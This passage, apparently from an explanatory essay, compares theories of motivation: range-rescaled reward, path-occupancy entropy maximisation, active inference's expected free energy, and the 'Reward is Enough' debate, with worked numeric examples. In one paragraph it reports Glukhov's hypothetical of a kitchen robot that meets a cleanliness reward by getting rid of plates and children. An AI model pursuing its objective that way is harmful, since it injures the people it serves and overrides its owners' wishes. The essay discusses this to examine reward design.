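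People would make this mistake if the brain rescaled each reward R by the range of rewards available:

v = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

With this rule, 10 points in the first pair and 1 point in the second both count as 1. The person therefore learns a value of 0.25 for the symbol worth 2.5 points and 0.75 for the symbol worth 0.75 points.

Rescaling may help because brain cells can fire only so fast. If they used one fixed scale for both sweets and houses, they could hardly distinguish one sweet from two. Rescaling works well when people mostly choose between options they learned about together. A single fixed reward for each payment can't explain the result, but a learner that maximises reward with a limited range of firing rates might still rescale in this way.

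### Occupying future paths

Some theorists think that maximising reward is the wrong starting point. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals try to keep as many future paths as possible open and to use them all. Food matters because a starving animal soon can't go anywhere. In their theory, an agent in situation s maximises

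V(s) = E Σ γᵗ[αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The first H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's action A in situation sₜ. The second is the entropy of the next situation S′ after action aₜ. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9. An agent that picks at random between four actions in a small room gets ln 4 = 1.39 per step, for a discounted total of 13.9 if it stays forever. A larger room with nine actions gives ln 9 = 2.20 per step, or 22.0 in total. If the agent must first spend three steps in a corridor where it has only one possible action, moving is worth 0.9³ × 22.0 = 16.0, which is still more than staying. Death has a value of zero because it leaves the agent with only one possible action forever.

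In one simulation, a path-occupying agent roamed four rooms and returned for food when its energy ran low, whereas an agent that got its reward from food spent most of its time near one food source. In another, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The path-occupying mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, but a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time.

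These comparisons show that path occupancy differs from a reward for food or survival, but not that it differs from every reward. A reward for novelty or variety could also send an agent around all four rooms, as it did for the simulated bird. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call occupancy an intrinsic reward, so in one sense they have only proposed an unusual reward function.

Unusually, this reward depends on the agent's own policy, because an action earns more when the agent rarely takes it. If the reward for each action in each situation is fixed, and the agent can see which situation it is in, there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time a situation recurs. A path-occupying agent, by contrast, keeps varying its behaviour even when it has nothing left to learn.

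Researchers could test whether adults maximise reward by giving them two familiar routes, one slightly better than the other. If the rewards are fixed, a maximiser should always take the better route, while a path-occupying agent should sometimes take the other. People probably would too, but this might be due to boredom or carelessness, so the experiment would also need to measure whether they give up some reward to keep more routes open. The path-occupancy theory fits the infants who walked around an empty room well, but it fits adults who eat the same breakfast every day less well.

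### Active inference

Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, describes goals as probabilities. An agent treats the observations it prefers as the ones it expects to make, and acts to bring them about. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, explain that it chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy, which is

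G(a) = −E[ln p*(o′)] − I(s′; o′)

Here G is not the return. The next observation is o′, and p* is the agent's preference for it, written as a probability. I(s′; o′) is how much the agent expects to learn from the observation about the hidden state of the world, s′.

The first term is the negative of expected utility, if the utility of an observation is ln p*(o). Making p* proportional to e^R turns any rewards R for a finite number of outcomes into such preferences. If no action teaches the agent anything, it makes the same choices as a reward maximiser. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that in one version of their simulations, where every action has a predictable result, an active-inference agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive.

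The two theories can predict different choices when an option provides information. Suppose a man's preferences, p*, are 0.7 for cake and 0.3 for fruit. He can take a slice of cake, or a closed box that has a 70% chance of containing cake and otherwise contains fruit. The cake has an expected free energy of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. For the box, the expected value of −ln p* is 0.61, but opening it also provides 0.61 units of information, so its expected free energy is zero. He takes the box because its expected free energy is lower, whereas he would take the cake if he maximised only the expected value of ln p*.

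He would also take the box if his reward included information gain. So his choice could refute a theory in which only dessert is rewarding, but it couldn't show whether active inference or curiosity as a reward explains what he did. The same problem arises with the thirsty monkeys that preferred to learn how much water was coming.

The full theory is even more flexible because it includes habits. In the version that Sweeney and colleagues describe, the probability of an action is proportional to

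π₀(a)e^(−κG(a))

where π₀(a) is how likely the agent is to take the action from habit, and κ (kappa) is how strongly expected free energy affects its choice. If a theorist sets κ to zero and copies π₀ from what the agent does, the formula fits any behaviour, much as a reward of +1 for whatever a person does would, so the preferences and habits need independent evidence too.

### Is reward enough?

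In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and colleagues supported their claim about intelligence with the example of a kitchen robot. To maximise even a simple reward for cleanliness, the robot would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where things go and persuade children to make less mess.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the robot might instead get rid of the plates and the children. This is a good reason to choose rewards carefully, but a weak objection to the claim about intelligence, because a robot would need considerable ability to remove them against the owners' wishes.

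Glukhov also argues that the claim repeats the mistake of behaviourism. Skinner tried to extend reinforcement from animal training to language and culture, and Silver and colleagues explain both through the pursuit of reward. They reply that their agents, unlike those of behaviourism, can build and use internal states. Glukhov answers that Skinner also allowed for internal states but gave them a minor role. But the size of that role matters a lot in practice, as Tolman showed with rats that learned a maze without food and used that knowledge once food was placed in it.

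The comparison with behaviourism is fairer when applied to how theorists use the word "reward". In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "reinforcement" has a clear meaning when a rat presses a lever for food. But he argued that Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves or make art because it is reinforcing meant little more than that they like doing it.

Economic man, the imaginary person who always pursues the most wealth, raises a similar problem. Glukhov argues that typical innovators can expect to gain almost nothing from their work, or even to lose by it, while other people get most of the benefit. Many criminals would also earn more over their lives in legal jobs. These cases are evidence that people don't maximise income, but Silver and colleagues don't claim that people do. Their claim is about what maximising reward could produce, so it doesn't require people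 to be good maximisers.

Someone who thinks that people maximise reward could count the innovator's fulfilment and the criminal's excitement as rewards alongside income. That may be correct, but it explains who starts a company only if researchers can measure, before people quit their jobs, how much fulfilment they expect.
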